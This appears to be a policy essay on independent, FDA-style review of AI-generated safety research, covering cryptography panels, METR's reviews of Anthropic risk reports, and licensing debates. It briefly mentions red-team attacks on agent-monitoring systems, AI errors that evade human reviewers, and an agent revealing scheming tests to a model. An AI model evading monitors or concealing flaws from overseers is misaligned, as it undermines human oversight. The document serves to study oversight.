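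The second panel was the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On 16 November, Anthropic gave several CIRG members AI-produced results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. The proofs had passed the proof checker Lean, as Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) noted. Two weeks later, CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

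The main result was a quantum method of attack on some structured lattices. Ignoring smaller factors, its running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured piece, k is the number of pieces, and poly(k) is some power of k. If k stays fixed and n grows, this increases far more slowly than cryptographers had expected, which sounds alarming. But the US standards keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k, and k makes the exponent larger. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. No conceivable computer could do that.

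The theorem was correct, but someone still had to work out whether it was a reason for concern. CIRG advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they can support. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more systems based on different mathematics, because it expected the attack to improve. This advice doesn't follow from the proof alone, since it also requires judgment about how attacks develop and the harm a delay would do. The reviewers used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would require, so this outside check depended partly on AI.

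CIRG asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. If a company publishes only successful attacks, or only successful safety methods, reviewers cannot tell how selective it has been. Drug sponsors have to submit their failed trials for a similar reason.

Some AI results don't get this kind of review. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and didn't name the affected systems. There are good security reasons for not naming them, but outside cryptographers can't check the companies' claim that the public faces no immediate threat.

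Proof checkers can't verify most safety research. A claim that training made a model less deceptive rests on experiments, so reviewers have to examine the data, the choice of tests and the analysis, as the FDA's statisticians do. Even where a formal proof is possible, someone has to decide whether the formal definition of "deceptive" or "safe" matches what people mean by the word. People may find that harder to agree on than the definition of Yang–Mills theory.

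### What the law requires

METR, Transluce and the two science panels did their reviews, or will do them, by agreement with the companies. Reuters reported that there were still no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews, and that companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. Existing AI laws mention outside experts but give them limited roles.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models and test them against attack, but lets them do it in-house. Under the Act, the European Commission also selects a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then investigate, appoint experts to test the model and ultimately restrict it or take it off the market, but it doesn't have to act. The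 panel is therefore advisory, like an FDA committee, but unlike one, it can raise a concern without waiting for officials to call a meeting.

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

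California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by saying it used none. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's emphasis on disclosure.

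OpenAI says its new assessors fulfill commitments it made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. None of the laws above deals specifically with AI-generated safety research.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Some people want AI companies to need permission before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a drug. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain complex algorithms off the market until their makers had shown in trials that the algorithms were safe and effective. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, made the most detailed case in its report *Safe before sale*. It recommended that companies need a regulator's approval at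 certain points during development, and that monitoring continue after release.

The main attraction of a licensing system is that it would shift the burden of proof to companies. Outside reviewers now have to negotiate for access, whereas a company that needed a license would have to supply whatever the agency required. The agency could also see raw data, as FDA staff do, without making it public.

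Critics such as Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, object that requiring permission in advance would delay useful products. It could also favor large companies, which can best afford the paperwork. Drug regulation has examples that support each side. An advisory committee's caution about olaparib looks wise in hindsight, but following another committee's advice to wait on selinexor would have made some patients wait more than a year longer for the drug.

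Drugs and AI models also differ in ways that make the comparison awkward. A drug application specifies a disease, a dose and a group of patients, and the trial measures an outcome that matters to them. A general-purpose model has no single use, and developers can change its behavior after release with new tools or instructions. Approval before release may also come too late, because a powerful AI system, unlike a drug on a company's shelf, can do damage while the company is still using it internally. The Ada Lovelace Institute's checkpoints during development would help, though inspectors would need to be inside the company much earlier.

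The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, compared AI regulation with the FDA in 2024 and pointed out that much of the FDA's power comes from others, such as doctors, insurers and whistleblowers. Hospitals and insurers, for example, restricted aducanumab after the FDA approved it. AI has few such outside checks so far. A business that wants to use a new model can read the company's own safety report and perhaps an outside review, but there is no counterpart to Medicare that can demand another trial before paying.

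## What non-binding review would achieve for AI-generated safety research

An FDA committee advises an agency that doesn't sell drugs, whereas an outside reviewer of AI safety research usually advises the company that produced the research and decides whether to deploy the model. Biogen would have been in the same position if it had convened the aducanumab panel, written the panel's questions and then decided whether to sell the drug.

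Non-binding review would probably restrain AI companies less than it restrains the FDA, though nobody has measured this for AI. The FDA's decisions matched 88% of its committees' votes, but the officials making them had their own staff's analysis and no revenue at stake. The law also keeps a drug off the market until the agency approves it, so a negative vote usually means a long wait. An AI company rarely needs anyone's permission to deploy a model, so a critical review delays nothing unless the company chooses to wait.

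In one respect, though, outside advice could matter more for AI-generated safety research than it did for aducanumab. Two groups of FDA reviewers had examined the aducanumab data before the panel met, and the panel took many of its best arguments from one of them. Outside reviewers of AI-generated safety research may be the first independent people to examine it, which would leave them more problems to find.

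### What the reviewers get to see

An AI company can decide not to ask for a review, just as the FDA can decide not to consult a committee. But drug sponsors must submit their failed trials, so Biogen couldn't have hidden ENGAGE, its failed trial of aducanumab. AI companies don't have to give outsiders a list of the safety studies their models have run, and reviewers can't ask for a negative result they don't know exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select.

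A company can also drop out of a review. In its assessment of four AI companies in early 2026, METR let participants leave without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

Reviewers who do get access to an AI company may see more than an FDA committee does, since committee members mostly work from summaries. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement that Anthropic gave METR metrics on how it trains its models, test scores for internal models and interviews with staff for a report published in November. That access is closer to what the FDA's statisticians get.

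Access of this kind can expose problems that don't appear in a summary. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that the company's models were not close to automating research. METR found that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no", in a survey METR already considered too small. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to accept that the risk was very low.

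The next report, in August, also sounded more certain in public than in private, though its public claim wasn't false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. According to the public version, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

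The public sees much less of the evidence than the reviewers do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Hospitals could check the aducanumab panel's reasoning against published papers, but readers of this assessment mostly have to trust METR.

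### Who words the question

The aducanumab panel had to vote on the FDA's questions as written, even though several members objected to them.

METR ran into a similar problem with Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models wouldn't fully automate research. METR replied that a large speedup short of full automation could also be dangerous. Because METR was writing its own review, it could point out that the question was too narrow and discuss the one it thought Anthropic had missed. AI reviewers can have more freedom to do this than FDA advisers, if their contracts allow it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, says auditors should generally define their own measures and criteria.

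### How independent the reviewers are

Federal conflict-of-interest law covers most FDA advisers, and the agency pays them. The rules for AI reviewers are mostly whatever the parties agree on. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

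Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails this kind of test. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is what the companies sell. It has only about 35 employees and shares a research center with some of the companies' staff, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with a bank regulator a malicious lie, and part of the argument about METR's funding is speculation. But METR has partly conceded the main point. In its account of the four-company assessment, it said that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgment calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It had also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

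METR still said in a published review that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion. The dependence may affect tone and minor findings more than the main verdict, but outsiders can't tell how many criticisms a reviewer chose not to make.

Future jobs may be as much of a problem for reviewers as current payments, as they are for FDA advisers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law by Ziosi and a dozen others, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but they show how small the pool of experts is. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move in either direction between audit work and the industry.

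People can't read everything that AI research agents produce, so reviewers will probably use AI to help them. Using a model from the company under review would create a conflict of interest with no close equivalent in drug review, and the model may miss the same mistakes that the company's research agents made. A rival's model would be safer, though it may still miss some of the same ones. Reviewers could test for this by planting studies with known errors and counting how many the model finds.

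### A hypothetical panel and 400 studies

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 400 safety studies in the months before a model's release, and 5% of them, or 20, have a serious flaw. An outside panel has time to read 20 studies and picks them at random. The chance that it reads at least one flawed study is about

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The panel has a 65% chance of reading at least one of the 20 flawed studies, but only a 5% chance of reading any particular one. On average it reads one and misses 19. If the company's case for release depends on a flawed study the panel missed, the review will probably not help.

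A sample with no flawed studies doesn't prove much either. If 54 of the 400 studies were flawed, the panel's sample would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

The results change a lot with who picks the studies and what a machine can check first:

| How the panel's 20 studies are chosen | Chance of reading at least one flawed study | Chance of reading a given flawed study |
|---|---|---|
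| At random from all 400 | About 64% | 5% |
| By the company, from careful work with a 1% flaw rate | About 18% | None if the company left it out |
| At random from the 40 studies that matter most to the decision (2 flawed) | 76% | 50% if it is among the 40 |
| At random from the 100 left after a machine has checked 300 (5 flawed) | 68% | 20% if it is among the 100 |

The company could bias the sample even in good faith by sending the work it is proudest of. It would be better for the panel to see the full list of studies, identify the ones the decision depends on and sample from those.

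The machine-checking row is based on the assumptions that the check catches every flaw in the 300 studies and that flaws are equally common in all 400. Both are unlikely. Machines are best at checking work with a clear right answer, and the worst mistakes may be in other work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on Claude's unsupervised attempts to fix alignment failures, is a good example of checkable work because benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix had succeeded. People still have to judge whether those benchmarks measure the right thing.

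All these figures also assume that a panel recognizes every flaw it reads. If it recognizes only half, the chance of catching anything in the random sample falls from 64% to about 40%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, predicts that AI-generated errors will be unusually hard to spot, because training a model to win human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

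Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how the studies add up. Agents that share the same weights and training tend to make related mistakes, so 400 studies that agree are much weaker evidence than they look. The usual formula for the effective number of independent results is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of studies and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, 400 studies are worth about 10 independent ones. A panel could read 20 sound studies and never notice this. It should therefore spend some of its time on how the company combined its results.

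Shared mistakes are at least easier for reviewers to find. If a single faulty test caused all 20 flaws, a panel that finds one flaw can trace the rest.

### Who could act on the advice

Aducanumab failed commercially because hospitals, insurers and above all Medicare wouldn't accept the evidence that had satisfied the FDA. Non-binding advice about AI-generated safety research would have more force if organizations in a similar position could act on it.

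Large customers, the closest match to the hospitals, could refuse to use a model until outsiders had reviewed its safety case, but they would often be judging a redacted report. They also have no say over models that a company uses only internally.

As a buyer of AI systems, a government could come closer to playing Medicare's role. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public agencies require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defense. But no single buyer is likely to matter as much to a leading AI company as Medicare did to Biogen.

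Insurers could in theory charge less to companies with good reviews, but for now many are avoiding the risk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. A blanket exclusion gives companies no reason to seek a better review, because it applies however careful they are. Medicare's restriction on aducanumab at least left open the possibility of broader coverage after further trials. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* found early signs that some insurers now look at a company's AI practices before offering coverage.

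State governments are starting to collect evidence. Ziosi describes California's disclosure law, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as a way for officials to check companies' claims about risk. Outside reviews would give officials a better idea of what to check.

Courts would usually get involved after something had gone wrong. If a company had ignored a written warning, the warning could help an injured person show that the company knew about the danger. That prospect might make companies take advice more seriously, or make them reluctant to ask for it in writing.

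### What advice can do without a veto

Advice works best when the company also wants to know the answer. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and that someone from the research group Redwood Research took part in a later three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A company has its own reasons to fix such weaknesses, so the reviewers didn't need a veto.

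Getting a company to follow non-binding advice is harder when the advice could slow a release. Reviewers can then publish their disagreement if their contract allows it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). It made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a company that disliked a review could use the same kind of clause to block it.

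A published disagreement also gives other people something to act on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said they seemed to have crossed it. Mowshowitz then backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence that the public version leaves out. Aducanumab's critics similarly got much of their information from records that two House committees obtained.

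Reviewers can ask a company for reasons but can't make it answer. OpenAI voluntarily explained which recommendations it had rejected for its gpt-oss models. Companies could promise to publish such a reply before they deploy a model, which would take little effort and go further than what the FDA did for the aducanumab panel.

Non-binding review cannot stop a deployment, and the advice often arrives too late to influence one. METR's review of the July models came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date its assessment covered. The aducanumab panel, by contrast, met before the FDA made its decision.

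### The case for binding review of a few decisions

The argument for a veto is strongest where a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse. That seems true of releasing a powerful model's weights, which a company can't take back, and of letting a model take over most of the safety research used to approve its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument supports a veto for the second decision, though they don't call for one. Scientists usually correct mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails. The FDA could keep studying aducanumab after approving it, and doctors could stop prescribing it. In alignment, however, an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, and that system might then help to assess the next one.

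A rough calculation shows why a veto might suit these decisions and not most others. Let H be the harm from deploying a model that reviewers were right to oppose, D the cost of blocking one that was in fact safe, and p the probability that the reviewers are right. Blocking the model is better on average if

p > D / (D + H).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewers need to be right more than half the time, but if a wrongful deployment is 50 times worse, a 2% chance that they are right is enough. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree most about H. The company is badly placed to estimate H because it collects the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm.

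*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation for the most advanced AI models, argues that a licensing system deserves serious consideration but that other measures need to come first. The idea briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that new models should be released after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Other officials wanted the government to see new models before release but not to be able to block them (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The executive order that followed was closer to their view and set up a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means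 for Businesses That Use AI*).

### The case against

Without a clear standard, reviewers with a veto would be enforcing their own opinions, and AI doesn't have a good standard yet. The FDA's "substantial evidence" standard leaves room for argument, but it refers to controlled trials with outcomes chosen in advance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that people still struggle to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement on the main risks.

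Reviewers might also be wrong about what they had seen. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and say the top two aren't feasible yet. Only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. Until those levels are feasible, an official approval could give the public more confidence than the review deserves. This is a better argument against letting reviewers certify a model as safe than against letting them block one.

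Binding power would probably change the reviewers' relationship with the company too. Anthropic has shown METR a great deal, including an estimate less reassuring than its public one, but it might have shared less with a reviewer that could stop a release. A law could compel access, as drug law does, but the government would need enough experts to know what to ask for. Officials would also have a strong reason to influence who sat on the panel, as they did with the vaccine committee.

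Londoño (2026) makes the political case against pre-approval in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londoño expects pre-approval to lead to regulatory capture, legal uncertainty and punishment of companies the government dislikes. The main example is from the summer of 2026, when the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't enforce that rule and shut the models down for weeks. Londoño says the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation.

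This example also weakens the case for relying on advice alone. The executive order had set up only voluntary review, but the government stopped the models anyway, using a power nobody had expected it to use. Londoño opposes an "FDA for AI" but thinks the informal system may be worse, because a process set by Congress would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal.
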